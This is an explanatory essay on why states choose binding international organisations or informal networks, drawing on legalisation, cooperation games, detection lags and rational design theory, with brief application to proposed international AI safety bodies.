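# Why states choose binding international organisations over informal networks, and what this means for AI safety bodies

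## Treaties, formal organisations and informal networks

Governments that want to work together on a shared problem can sign a treaty, or go further and found an organisation with its own staff and powers. They can also do neither, and have their ministers or officials meet from time to time to agree on what each country will do at home. Scholars of international relations have studied this choice for decades, mostly in arms control, trade, finance and the environment. It has become topical again because governments have created several AI bodies since 2023 and there are proposals for an international AI safety organisation.

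The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a formal organisation, founded by treaty, that verifies that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Seventy states signed the treaty, called the Statute, on 26 October 1956 (Bechhoefer and Stein, *Atoms for Peace*, 1957). Under the Statute, a Board of Governors carries out the agency's functions and decides most questions by majority vote. The article on safeguards, the agency's word for its checks, gives inspectors access at all times to the places, data and people they need to account for the material. In 2024, by its own count, the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field.

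The G20, a group of large economies whose leaders meet to discuss global financial and economic problems, has no treaty and no secretariat. The country chairing it supplies temporary staff, then hands the job to the next chair, as Vabulas and Snidal (2020) describe in *Cooperation under Autonomy*. The G20 still matters because its members use it to steer the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which has both a treaty and a large bureaucracy.

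### What "binding organisation" runs together

People who ask for a "binding organisation" usually picture something like the IAEA, and the phrase combines three separate ideas: legal obligation, delegation and centralisation. An agreement is legally binding when it creates a duty under international law, whether or not anyone can enforce that duty. Delegation means that states authorise a body or an official to act, decide or judge on their behalf. Centralisation means that one body carries out a shared task, such as collecting information, instead of each state doing it separately. The IAEA has all three features, since its members have treaty duties, its inspectors act on authority that states have given them, and a single agency checks compliance so that governments don't have to check one another.

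An exchange from early 2026 shows why the definition of "binding" leaves out enforcement. On 29 January, according to a report by the IAEA (2026), the agency wrote to Iran that without declarations, reports and access it could not rule out that declared nuclear material had gone missing. Iran replied on 2 February that acts of aggression and continuing threats had made the normal implementation of safeguards legally untenable. The agency stopped all field verification in Iran that month, the IAEA's Director General (2026) told the Board in June. A legal duty could not by itself bring the inspectors back. But the safeguards agreement still shaped the dispute, because the agency kept reporting on Iran's compliance with its terms and Iran offered a legal excuse when it could have simply refused.

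Centralisation and delegation often occur together, but they are distinct. The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, an informal group of states, has what Vabulas and Snidal call a "virtual" secretariat, which can organise meetings but do nothing more. This centralises a task but delegates almost no authority. In *Why States Act through Formal International Organizations*, Abbott and Snidal (1998) identified centralisation and independence as the key properties of formal organisations. Independence here means a body's freedom to act without going back to its members each time, and states create it by delegating.

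*Soft Pooling* (2024), a study of informal bodies, distinguishes delegation, in which states authorise someone to act for them, from pooling, in which they take decisions together. States pool decisions on the IAEA's Board, where a government can lose a vote. G20 governments also pool decisions, but they create no legal duty by doing so and delegate authority to nobody.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

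In *The Concept of Legalization*, Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000) describe how "legal" an international arrangement is on three scales: obligation, precision and delegation. An arrangement can be high on one and low on another.

Obligation is high when states accept a rule as law, so that others can judge their conduct by the rules and procedures of international law. A state that breaches the rule must then make reparation, and injured states may take limited countermeasures. Obligation is lowest in texts whose drafters expressly denied any legal intent, such as the 1975 Helsinki Final Act on security and cooperation in Europe. Many treaties are legally binding but fall between these extremes. The UN climate convention requires parties to act, but only after considering their own national priorities and circumstances. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if it decides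 for itself that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, a clause taken from the 1963 treaty that bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

Precision is how exactly a rule specifies what states must do. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise, while "do not drive recklessly" leaves whoever applies the rule to decide what counts as reckless. In domestic law, that is usually a court. Between states there is often no court, so the governments that the rule is supposed to restrain interpret it themselves. Vagueness is therefore a bigger problem in a treaty than in a statute.

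In this scheme, delegation is the authority that states give third parties to implement and interpret rules, settle disputes and sometimes make further rules. At the lowest level of delegation, states settle disputes through political bargaining. Higher levels use mediation, then arbitration, and finally courts whose decisions are binding. For making and carrying out rules, the lowest level provides only a forum for negotiation, the middle levels add monitoring and publicity, and the highest has binding regulations with central enforcement.

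*The Concept of International Delegation* states that precision indicates a high level of legalisation but may indicate a low level of delegation. When a treaty gives a body broad authority, vague terms increase that body's power. At the 1998 conference that adopted the charter of the International Criminal Court, the United States pressed for clear and specific definitions of each crime to avoid a broad delegation.

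Rating obligation, precision and delegation as either high or low gives eight combinations. Abbott and colleagues reserve the term "hard" law for cases where all three, or at least obligation and delegation, are high, as in the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. US–Soviet arms control treaties were binding and precise but delegated little. The G7, a group of rich democracies, is low on all three. They class the World Bank as low on obligation and precision and moderate on delegation, even though a treaty founded it. This is because they are rating the norms the Bank administers, which leave its staff to exercise judgement. Legal obligation can therefore lie in the instrument that creates a body and in the rules or decisions that the body later produces.

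The scheme deliberately leaves out whether states comply, because otherwise nobody could use it to ask whether law improves compliance. It also leaves out how demanding the rules are, since a declaration with no legal force can have exactly the same content as a treaty. Centralisation has no scale of its own and has to be judged separately.

### The spectrum of arrangements

A formal international organisation is a body that states create by treaty or an equivalent legal act, with member states and a permanent secretariat. An informal intergovernmental organisation is a group of states that meets regularly and has explicit shared expectations, but lacks a founding treaty, a permanent secretariat of its own, or both. A transgovernmental network is a group of ministries, regulators or agencies from different states that cooperate regularly without their governments creating a new legal body.

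Vabulas and Snidal (2011), in *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)*, arranged the possibilities from least to most formal. The table below restates their spectrum.

| Arrangement | What holds it together | Meetings and staff | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No organisation | Nothing; each state looks after itself | Chance contact | A theoretical baseline |
| Norms | Unspoken understanding | None | Customary international law |
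| Explicit agreement | An oral deal or a communiqué | No independent staff | The Plaza accord on exchange rates |
| Formal consultations | The aim of reaching a more formal deal | A limited number of meetings | Six-party talks on North Korea |
| Conference series | The aim of dialogue among invited guests | Limited meetings, borrowed staff | Copenhagen climate conference |
| Informal intergovernmental organisation | Shared expectations among members | Recurrent meetings, no independent secretariat | G8, G20 |
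| One-off formal agreement | A treaty | Meetings for a limited time, perhaps a secretariat | Convention against Torture |
| Informal group inside a formal organisation | A loose coalition of members | Meetings on demand | The "Quint" within NATO |
| Formal committee inside a formal organisation | A specialised task | Reports to the parent body's secretariat | UN working groups |
| Formal organisation | A treaty | Regular meetings, independent secretariat | World Trade Organization, NATO |
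| Autonomous organisation | A treaty | Law-making bodies and central enforcement | European Union |

The order is rough, as its makers admit, because formality has more than one dimension. A one-off treaty creates firmer duties than the G20 does but may have far less organisation behind it. Real bodies also do not fit neatly into one category. Vabulas and Snidal's later data set counts only groups with neither a treaty nor a secretariat. It includes 149 of these and lists another 235 as borderline cases.

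Manulak and Snidal, in *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, find that informal organisations grew from 27 in 1990 to over 140, while formal ones grew only from 320 to 340. Abbott and Biersteker, in *Informality in Global Governance*, use a different data set and find a smaller rise in informal organisations, from 28 to 82 by 2014. The totals depend on what counts as an informal organisation, but both data sets show formal organisations growing very slowly over the same years.

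The table has no row for transgovernmental networks. They resemble informal intergovernmental organisations in their legal basis and staffing, but differ in who takes part. Vabulas and Snidal leave networks out of their count because lower-level officials cannot make broad political commitments for their states and mostly handle technical questions and implementation. In Manulak and Snidal's account, leaders set the direction in informal organisations, and networks of specialised departments then carry it out.

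The boundary is unclear in practice. Vabulas and Snidal listed the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors agree on common standards, as an informal organisation in 2011, but conceded that its permanent secretariat makes it an imperfect fit. Westerwinter, Abbott and Biersteker class it as a transgovernmental network in *Informal Governance in World Politics*. That label seems better because the participants are national authorities who write standards without legal force and then apply them at home.

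States also use several forms of cooperation at once. They try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons through the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA and informal groups such as the Proliferation Security Initiative, which organises the interception of weapons shipments. A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that deal with the same subject and have no hierarchy among them.

Treaties and organisations can exist without each other. Abbott and colleagues rate the 1963 test-ban treaty, which created no organisation, as binding and quite precise, with almost no delegated authority. Vabulas and Snidal list the Asia-Pacific Group on Money Laundering as having a secretariat but no treaty, and the Euro-Group of finance ministers, from 2009 on, as a standing group with a treaty but no secretariat. A government that will never admit inspectors may still sign a precise treaty, and one that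 rejects any treaty may still help pay for a shared staff. A proposal to copy the IAEA in a new field therefore combines several proposals, and governments can accept some and reject others.

### The form that would work and the form states will accept

Whether a form of cooperation would solve a problem and whether governments would agree to it are separate questions that are easily confused. An effective form has the features the problem demands, such as monitoring if states could otherwise cheat unseen. An acceptable form is one that the states whose participation matters will join. Much of what these states weigh is sovereignty cost, the loss of freedom to decide that a state accepts when it takes on obligations or delegates authority.

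Abbott and colleagues describe softer forms as common where states contest the norms and guard their autonomy, and so will not accept anything harder. In some fields, states write precise rules without legal force because binding ones would be politically infeasible. The form then reflects what governments could agree on, which may or may not be enough. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, concludes that if domestic politics has driven the rise of informal bodies, many of them may be poorly suited to the problems they are meant to handle.

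The most binding form available is not necessarily the most effective. Abbott and colleagues refuse to rank more law above less, and they cite Judith Goldstein and Lisa Martin's argument that more legalised trade rules can be a problem for liberal trade policy. States' past choices do not show which form is more effective either. Vabulas and Snidal report that 32 percent of informal organisations deal mainly with security, against 4 percent of formal ones. This may be because informal bodies suit security work better, or because governments will tolerate nothing stronger there.

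What governments will accept can also change. In 1985 they signed a convention to protect the ozone layer that was binding but mostly encouraged action in general terms. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 with precise, elaborate rules, and the parties later added a procedure for dealing with non-compliance. An arrangement that looks too weak when signed may be an early step towards a stronger one, although Vabulas and Snidal warn against assuming that every informal body is on its way to becoming formal.

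Judging a proposed body therefore requires answering five questions in order, because choosing a form before identifying the obstacle is guesswork.

1. What blocks cooperation? States may be tempted to cheat, may disagree over which agreement to adopt, or may lack information about one another or about the problem itself.
2. Which features of an institution would deal with that obstacle?
3. What would legal obligation and delegated authority add to those features, and what would they cost?
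4. What would an informal arrangement save, and what would states give up by choosing it?
5. Which governments can block the form that would work, or would rather have a different one? This comes last so that guesses about what governments will refuse do not colour the judgement of what the problem needs.

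## Finding out what stands in the way of cooperation

Governments sometimes fail to cooperate because no agreement would leave all of them better off. Game theorists call this Deadlock, and a better institution will not help. An institution is only useful if an agreement would benefit all of them but something stops them from reaching it or sticking to it.

Usually one of two problems stands in the way of cooperation. States face an enforcement problem when each would gain by breaking an agreement that benefits them all, and the problem is worse the more they would gain. They face a distribution problem when they disagree over which of several agreements to adopt, because each agreement favours different states. Missing information can make either problem worse. A government may not know whether others are keeping the agreement (uncertainty about behaviour), or what consequences an action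 or an agreement will have (uncertainty about the state of the world).

### Three simple games

Scholars often tell these problems apart with games in which two states each choose between two actions. A table lists what each state gets from every combination of choices. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is the payoff to the state on the left and the second to the state at the top. The numbers are invented.

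In a pure coordination problem, two states want to make the same choice but don't care which one. For example, they may have to agree on the procedures that aircraft follow when crossing between their airspaces.

| | State B: procedure 1 | State B: procedure 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **State A: procedure 1** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **State A: procedure 2** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) gives air traffic control guidelines as an example of the very few international agreements that may need no special enforcement arrangements. Once both states use the same procedure, neither gains by departing from it.

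In Battle of the Sexes, both states want an agreement but prefer different ones. The name comes from a story about a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Fearon's trade example fits this game, because the United States and France both wanted a trade deal but disagreed over whether France would make a particular concession, and neither would back down.

| | France: deal with the concession | France: deal without it |
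|---|---|---|
| **United States: deal with the concession** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **United States: deal without it** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both governments prefer either deal to no deal, so in this game neither would abandon a deal after signing it. The difficulty is getting one of them to give way first.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is different because states are still tempted to cheat after they have agreed. For example, two rivals that have promised to limit their missiles may each still be tempted to build more.

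| | State B: keep the limit | State B: break it |
|---|---|---|
| **State A: keep the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State A: break it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 5 by breaking it and only 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the limit, A gets 1 by breaking it too and 0 by keeping it. A therefore does better by breaking the limit, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both break it and get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had kept it.

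### From the game to the institution

Fearon traces the link between games and institutions to Arthur Stein and Duncan Snidal, who both argued that international institutions differ because they deal with different types of problem. Stein classed the US–Soviet Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), agreements dividing up the coffee market, and the overuse of shared resources as Prisoner's Dilemmas. He classed product standards and the conventions on radio and air traffic as coordination problems. In *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), Snidal warned against treating the Prisoner's Dilemma as the only model of cooperation, because coordination problems have very different properties.

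States with a pure coordination problem need somewhere to meet and a clear record of what they chose. Inspectors and courts would add little, since nobody gains by leaving the agreement. States in a Battle of the Sexes need help choosing, for example by negotiating several issues together so that a government that loses on one can win on another. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, states need to know who is complying and have reason to expect that cheating would leave them worse off.

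In *Interests, power, and multilateralism*, Martin (1992) applied this reasoning to multilateral arrangements, in which many states cooperate under shared rules. She argued that these arrangements can be a feasible and efficient solution to coordination problems but not to collaboration problems, her term for problems that resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma. One likely reason is that deterring cheating means singling out the state that cheats, which is difficult under rules that treat all members alike.

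States can solve some Prisoner's Dilemmas without an organisation that has inspectors. The 1963 test-ban treaty needed none, because each superpower could easily tell whether the other had resumed testing in the atmosphere and could reply in kind. How strong an institution states need depends on how tempting cheating is and how soon others would notice it.

### When the threat of retaliation is enough

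*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) pointed out that no world government enforces agreements, but states can still realise common interests. Cooperation theorists explained this by noting that states usually face the same problem repeatedly, so a state that cheats now may lose the other side's cooperation later. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal) describes the literature as resting on the "folk theorem", a game theory result showing that cooperation is possible when a game repeats.

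Whether the threat of losing future cooperation works depends on the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a state values a benefit one period from now relative to the same benefit today. At a discount factor of 0.8, a benefit of 10 next year is worth 8 now. Impatient leaders are one reason for a low discount factor. Fearon also lists unstable governments, elections, domestic pressure to renege and chance events that change what an agreement is worth.

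Call the payoff from cheating on a partner who cooperates T (for temptation), the payoff from mutual cooperation R and the payoff when both defect P. Write δ for the discount factor. Suppose each state cooperates until it sees the other cheat and then never cooperates again, a strategy known as the "grim trigger". A state that keeps the agreement forever gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A state that cheats gets T once and P in every period after that, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

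δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what a state gains by cheating for one period, and the bottom is the difference between its payoff from cheating successfully and its payoff when the other side retaliates.

With R = 3 and P = 1, cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.33 when the temptation T is 4, and at least 0.5 when T is 5, as in the missile table. A state with a discount factor of 0.4 would therefore keep the agreement when T is 4 but break it when T is 5, even though both states value mutual cooperation the same in each case.

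Permanent retaliation (the "grim trigger") is the harshest response available in this game, so sustaining cooperation with a more forgiving one would require a higher discount factor. Fearon uses the grim trigger for convenience and says none of his substantive results depend critically on it. The threat also has to be believable. Koremenos and colleagues point out that when members must apply sanctions themselves, the arrangement lasts only if they have an incentive to apply them.

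### What inspection is worth

So far the calculation assumes that the other side discovers a breach after one period. The detection lag is the number of periods between a breach and its discovery by the other parties. If the lag is *k* periods, a cheating state collects T for *k* periods before its payoff drops to P. The same algebra then gives

δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The threshold is the same, but the discount factor raised to the power *k* now has to reach it. The table shows this calculation for T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and a discount factor of 0.8. A state that keeps the agreement gets a total payoff worth 15 today.

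| Detection lag (periods) | δᵏ (must be at least 0.5) | Total value of cheating | Lowest discount factor that deters cheating | Is cheating deterred at 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 9.0 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.64 | 12.2 | 0.71 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.512 | 14.8 | 0.79 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.41 | 16.8 | 0.84 | No |

An inspectorate that shortened the lag from four periods to three would make a failing agreement stable, without making anyone more trustworthy or any punishment more severe. Shortening the lag further, from three periods to one, would not change what this state does, but the agreement would then survive even if a less patient government, with a discount factor of 0.5, took over.

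Reducing the temptation to cheat can partly replace inspection. With T = 4 the threshold is 0.33, so the same state would still comply with a lag of four periods but would cheat with a lag of five. Negotiators who can't get intrusive inspection might look for limits that are less profitable to break.

All these figures are invented, and nobody can look up a government's discount factor or the value it puts on cheating. The calculation shows which quantities matter and how they trade off, but it cannot establish that an actual treaty needs inspections every three months.

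Fearon derives the same rule for continuous time. In his model, *r* is the rate at which states discount the future, and Δ is the time they need to detect cheating and respond to it. A state's payoff is *a* from cheating, *z* from the agreement and −*c* when cooperation breaks down. His condition can be rearranged as e^(−rΔ) ≥ (a − z)/(a + c), where the left-hand side corresponds to δᵏ. Because Δ includes response time, fast inspectors are of little use if the governments they report to then take years to agree on what to do.

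### Why a long future can delay agreement

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma suggests that cooperation should be easiest between states that care a lot about the future. Fearon accepts this for enforcement but argues that the same patience can make agreement harder to reach. In his view, almost every attempt at cooperation involves problems of both coordination and cheating, so it is a mistake to ask which of the two a problem is. States first have to bargain over which deal to adopt and then enforce it.

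Fearon models the bargaining as a war of attrition. Two states can choose between two deals, each prefers a different one, and each holds out in the hope that the other will concede. While they hold out, neither enjoys the benefits of cooperation. If both expect the eventual deal to last and both value the future highly, each stands to gain a lot over time from getting its preferred deal and loses relatively little by waiting another year. Both states therefore bargain harder.

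In one example, the better deal is worth 20 percent more than the worse one, and leaders discount future benefits by 10 percent a year. In the slowest case the model allows, the states reach agreement within a year about 63 percent of the time, and the average delay is one year. The formula implies that halving the discount rate to 5 percent would double the average delay to two years. If the states expect to be unable to enforce either deal, they have no reason to bargain seriously.

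The model's main weakness is that it allows only two deals. Real negotiators can usually propose something in between, and Fearon concedes that it is unclear from bargaining theory whether patience still causes delay when they can. Long standoffs are still possible if each side is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because a side can then hold out to show that it can manage without one.

Trade talks fit the argument fairly well. In the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only when the US negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. In the Uruguay Round two decades later, the United States and the European Community let deadlines pass while each waited for the other to give way on farm subsidies. Fearon argues that governments fought so hard over the terms because they expected the result to bind them.

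The longer states expect an organisation's rules to last, the more they have at stake in the initial negotiation and the longer they may hold out, so a proposal for a strong, permanent organisation may take longer to agree. An existing organisation can make bargaining easier by providing precedents, setting rules for who makes offers and when, and making a breakdown more politically damaging, but governments still negotiating a founding treaty do not yet have that help.

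### Telling the obstacles apart in practice

Filling in a payoff table for a real dispute is difficult because the analyst has to decide how each government ranks the outcomes. Fearon complains that cooperation theory offered no guidance on this and that most of the argument is hidden in the choice of rankings. Failed talks do not reveal the rankings either, since Deadlock, fear of cheating and hard bargaining can each prevent a treaty.

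US–Soviet arms control shows how the obstacles can overlap. In the 1950s the Soviet Union rejected on-site inspection, and US administrations said they could not enforce a disarmament agreement without it. Serious bargaining began in the early 1960s over atmospheric tests, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. Satellites later made it possible to negotiate limits on missiles and missile defences in SALT. By then, according to Fearon, the main obstacle was settling who would back down on the numbers and on which weapons to count.

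Fearon thinks that explaining this as an enforcement problem solved by technology overstates the role of monitoring. In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote in a memo that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up its bargaining power for little in return. Fearon takes this as evidence that Washington was holding out for better terms. He also discusses a study of the period by Matthew Evangelista, who thinks most US officials preferred an arms race to any conceivable agreement, which would make this a case of Deadlock. The memo supports Fearon's reading of Dulles, but it can't establish what the whole administration wanted.

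Negotiating records can also mislead because of what they leave out. Governments rarely put much effort into negotiating agreements they expect others to break. Anyone who studies only serious negotiations will therefore find plenty of hard bargaining and little fear of cheating, even if that fear prevented many other negotiations from starting. Fearon recommends looking at a whole issue over time and asking whether leaders believe they are missing out on large gains because they can't enforce a deal. If so, they should be looking for better ways to monitor one another.

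Enforcement is sometimes a bigger obstacle than distribution. Drezner (2000) tested whether enforcement or bargaining problems undermine economic sanctions imposed jointly by several states, and concluded that the cause was enforcement. Governments go back on their commitments, or private firms evade the sanctions for profit. Analysts therefore have to identify the main obstacle issue by issue. Koremenos and colleagues use distinctions of this kind to predict how states will design their institutions.

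### Where the calculation stops working

The missile example gives both states the same payoffs, which real agreements rarely do. Suppose a deal gives one state 4 and the other 2, with T = 5 and P = 1 as before. The threshold falls to 0.25 for the favoured state and rises to 0.75 for the other. At a discount factor of 0.8, the disadvantaged state will cheat if it can escape detection for two periods, rather than the four it would need on equal terms. Unfair agreements therefore need more inspection.

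Dependence has the opposite effect. If a breakdown would leave the disadvantaged state with −1 instead of 1, its threshold drops back to 0.5. Fearon describes a state as more powerful on an issue the less it suffers without cooperation. States that are weaker in this sense will accept worse deals. Inequality can also change which game the states are playing. Martin describes the United States as in a "suasion game" over NATO, in which it contributed a disproportionately large share of the resources because it was so much more powerful than its allies.

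Retaliation is harder to organise when more states are involved. If one of twenty states breaks an emissions limit, the others can punish it by polluting more themselves, but this also hurts every state that complied. They could impose a targeted penalty such as a tariff, but each would prefer that another state bear the cost. Koremenos and colleagues note that Oye dealt with large groups mainly by breaking their interactions into pairs, which they say doesn't work for problems that need everyone to act together.

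More parties can speed up the bargaining, however, because if one state holds out too long, the rest may go ahead without it. France and Germany threatened to do this to Britain when talks stalled over the Single European Act, which created the European Community's internal market. The threat is much weaker against a state whose participation is essential.

Retaliation also fails when a breach brings a gain that nobody can later take away. Fearon's example is a civil war in which the factions agree to share power. If one then seizes the state and destroys its opponents, nobody is left to retaliate. Koremenos and colleagues similarly leave out crises in which immediate incentives overwhelm longer-term considerations.

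In the missile example, deterrence weakens quickly if a secret build-up gives the cheating state a lasting advantage. Suppose the state gets 2.5 in each period after discovery instead of 1. The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and a state with a discount factor of 0.8 will now cheat if the detection lag is longer than one period. If it gets 3 or more in each period after discovery, it does at least as well as it did under the agreement, and punishment will not deter it at any discount factor below 1. Limits on AI development could have the same problem if a short lead turned into a lasting one. Inspectors would then have to find the preparations early enough for other states to stop the breach, because the prospect of later punishment would not prevent it.

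## What rational design theory predicts from the problem

In 2001, Koremenos and colleagues proposed a set of predictions about how the obstacles states face shape the institutions they are likely to build. They called their approach "rational design" because it assumes that governments deliberately choose an institution's features to deal with particular problems.

Rational design theory defines an institution broadly, as any explicit arrangement that international actors negotiate and that requires, forbids or permits some behaviour. The World Health Organization qualifies, and so does diplomatic immunity, which has no staff and no means of enforcement. The definition excludes tacit understandings because nobody negotiated them. The theory therefore covers treaties, formal organisations and any informal arrangement that the parties have explicitly agreed.

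The theory makes four assumptions. States and other self-interested actors design institutions on purpose to advance their joint interests. They value future gains enough for cooperation to be possible. Setting up and taking part in an institution requires effort and resources, for example to negotiate at length or guard against cheating. Finally, states are risk-averse, so they prefer a certain outcome to a gamble with the same average result.

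The second assumption limits the theory to problems where cooperation is already within reach, so an analyst can't use the theory to determine whether a particular problem is one of them. That still takes the kind of calculation in the previous section.

### Five design features and sixteen conjectures

The theory is meant to explain five features of institutions. Membership is who may join. The G7 admits only rich countries, while the UN takes in almost every state. Scope is the range of issues covered, including bargains that link one issue to another. The Non-Proliferation Treaty links two by offering peaceful nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons. Centralisation, as before, means that one body carries out a shared task. Control is how members make decisions together, and the authors look mainly at voting rules and vetoes.

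The fifth feature, flexibility, comes in two kinds. Adaptive flexibility lets a member temporarily depart from the rules without changing them, as when a government restricts steel imports for a time after a sudden surge. Transformative flexibility lets members change the rules. Commodity agreements, for example, typically expire after five to seven years, and the parties then have to negotiate again.

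Control and centralisation can vary separately. If members replace unanimity with majority voting, each of them loses some control, but no task moves to a central body. A central statistics office centralises work but usually takes little or no control away from anyone.

Six characteristics of the problem are supposed to explain these choices. Two are the severity of the distribution problem and the severity of the enforcement problem. The severity of the enforcement problem is measured by the lowest discount factor at which cooperation can survive, the threshold calculated in the previous section. Another characteristic is the number of actors whose behaviour matters, including differences in their size and power. This number depends on the issue, unlike membership, which states decide.

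The remaining three are kinds of uncertainty. Two are already familiar, uncertainty about behaviour and about the state of the world. The third is uncertainty about preferences, which means not knowing what other governments really want. All three came up when European governments restricted imports of American beef produced with hormones. It was unclear whether these governments wanted to protect consumers' health or farmers' profits (preferences). At first there was also scientific doubt about whether the hormones were dangerous (the state of the world). An obvious solution was to label the beef and let shoppers decide, but someone would have had to check that sellers' labels were honest (behaviour).

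The authors combined these characteristics and features into sixteen claims, which they called conjectures because they adapted them from existing mathematical models without formally deriving them. Each conjecture describes what happens when one characteristic changes and everything else stays the same. Eight companion studies compared the conjectures with particular cases, and *Rational Design* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) collected the results. The last two columns of the table count the findings for and against each conjecture, including qualified ones.

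| | As this increases | States choose | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | Severity of the enforcement problem | More restrictive membership | 0 | 3 |
| M2 | Uncertainty about preferences | More restrictive membership | 2 | 0 |
| M3 | Severity of the distribution problem | More inclusive membership | 3 | 0 |
| S1 | Number of actors and the differences among them | Wider scope | 0 | 0 |
| S2 | Severity of the distribution problem | Wider scope | 1 | 1 |
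| S3 | Severity of the enforcement problem | Wider scope | 1 | 0 |
| C1 | Uncertainty about behaviour | More centralisation | 2 | 1 |
| C2 | Uncertainty about the state of the world | More centralisation | 2 | 1 |
| C3 | Number of actors | More centralisation | 2 | 0 |
| C4 | Severity of the enforcement problem | More centralisation | 3 | 1 |
| V1 | Number of actors | Less control for each member | 0 | 1 |
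| V2 | Inequality among contributors | More unequal control | 1 | 0 |
| V3 | Uncertainty about the state of the world | More power for each member to block unwanted outcomes | 2 | 0 |
| F1 | Uncertainty about the state of the world | More flexibility | 5 | 0 |
| F2 | Severity of the distribution problem | More flexibility | 3 | 1 |
| F3 | Number of actors | Less flexibility | 1 | 0 |

### Why states centralise

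States that enforce cooperation by threatening retaliation need to know who has cheated. If they sometimes mistake compliance for cheating, or miss cheating, they gain less from cooperating. A central body can collect this information for everyone, which is the reasoning behind C1. Koremenos and colleagues cite a model of the "law merchant" system, in which a central official records how each trader has behaved, tells prospective partners and awards damages. A trader who cheats one partner therefore risks losing others.

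A central body can also help states interpret each other's actions. A government that raises a tariff may be cheating or punishing another state for cheating. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) need central authorisation before they retaliate, so other members are unlikely to mistake retaliation for cheating.

C2 applies when states don't know the consequences of their actions. They can then save money by doing research together. Joint research is harder when each state has reasons to hide or distort what it knows, but a central body can still help by setting the terms on which states exchange information.

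A larger number of states favours centralisation (C3), partly because separate negotiations multiply. Five states can form 10 pairs, but twenty can form 190. In a large group, the threat of losing one partner may also not be enough to stop a state from cheating. Other states may have to join in the punishment, so they need to hear about the breach. The International Coffee Organization helped by pooling importing countries' reports on what exporters had shipped.

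C4 covers cases where states are strongly tempted to cheat even though there are few of them and they can see what the others are doing. Better information won't be enough, so they may authorise a third party to judge disputes and enforce the rules. In the missile example from the previous section, C1 is about shortening the detection lag and C4 is about making cheating less profitable.

Most of the mechanisms that Koremenos and colleagues describe under C4 are far from coercive, because states are reluctant to give up sovereignty. The World Bank can withhold money from weaker states. Other organisations can expose a breach and so damage a government's reputation abroad or its standing at home. Under the 1998 Anti-Bribery Convention, countries prosecute bribery in their own courts, and a central inspection system checks that they police their own firms.

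Governments also worry that a central body will waste money or expand its authority, so rational design theory predicts that the overall level of centralisation will stay low. A severe enforcement problem should produce more centralisation than a mild one, but there may still not be much.

None of the five features measures whether an agreement is legally binding. Koremenos and colleagues describe the International Labour Organization as highly formalised but not very centralised in its work. An informal group of ministries with a shared data office could be more centralised than a binding treaty that leaves each party to watch the others. Koremenos and colleagues consider legal form mainly as part of flexibility, because they treat "soft" law as one way for states to cope with uncertainty. High uncertainty is therefore, if anything, a reason to make an agreement less binding.

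Neither of the two studies that supported C4 without qualification involved states delegating power to an international organisation. One was about private firms that take commercial disputes to arbitration. In the other, the central actor was essentially the United States, which supplied dollars to the European Payments Union, a system for settling trade balances after the Second World War. These findings are therefore not a precedent for founding an enforcement body by treaty.

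### Few members or many

Koremenos and colleagues expected states to restrict membership when enforcement problems are severe (M1). Members of a larger group are more tempted to let others do the work, and, as in the earlier emissions example, punishing one member can hurt all those that complied. Both problems are smaller in a small group. If only members benefit, outsiders also have a reason to accept the rules so that they can join.

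This only works if members can withhold the benefits. An alliance can refuse to defend a country that hasn't joined, but nobody can exclude a country from the benefits of an intact ozone layer.

A severe distribution problem instead favours wider membership (M3). When only two states cooperate, each may worry that the other is gaining more. This worry fades as more states join. A larger membership also allows more trades, so a state that does badly against one partner can make up for it by doing well against another.

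Suppose several countries share a fishery. Each is tempted to exceed its quota, and they disagree over how large the quotas should be. M1 implies a small membership because of the first problem, and M3 implies a large one because of the second, so membership rules cannot solve both. Koremenos and colleagues suggest addressing one of the problems with a different design feature. For example, the countries could keep the group small to deter cheating and settle the quota dispute by widening the agreement's scope to include trade concessions for those that accept less fish.

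The theory doesn't predict when states will use one feature rather than another, so the designer still has to decide which problem membership should solve. The authors also warn that the conjectures may not be consistent with one another, because some rest on different assumptions. M1 comes from models in which all the states share a goal, whereas M2 assumes that some don't and that demanding entry conditions will keep them out.

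### Why states leave room to change course

A risk-averse government may refuse a rigid commitment if it can't foresee the effects. Under F1, flexibility solves this problem by letting the government take the benefits now and adjust the commitment later. The Antarctic Treaty gave its parties thirty years to learn how it worked, during which any change needed unanimous consent. After that, a single state could press for renegotiation under majority rule.

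Fearon argues that states bargain harder when they expect the terms to last. Conjecture F2, which predicts more flexible agreements when states disagree more over how to divide the gains, offers a way to reduce this problem. A shorter agreement reduces what states can win or lose in the first negotiation, and they still have a reason to comply with it if they expect to follow it with another.

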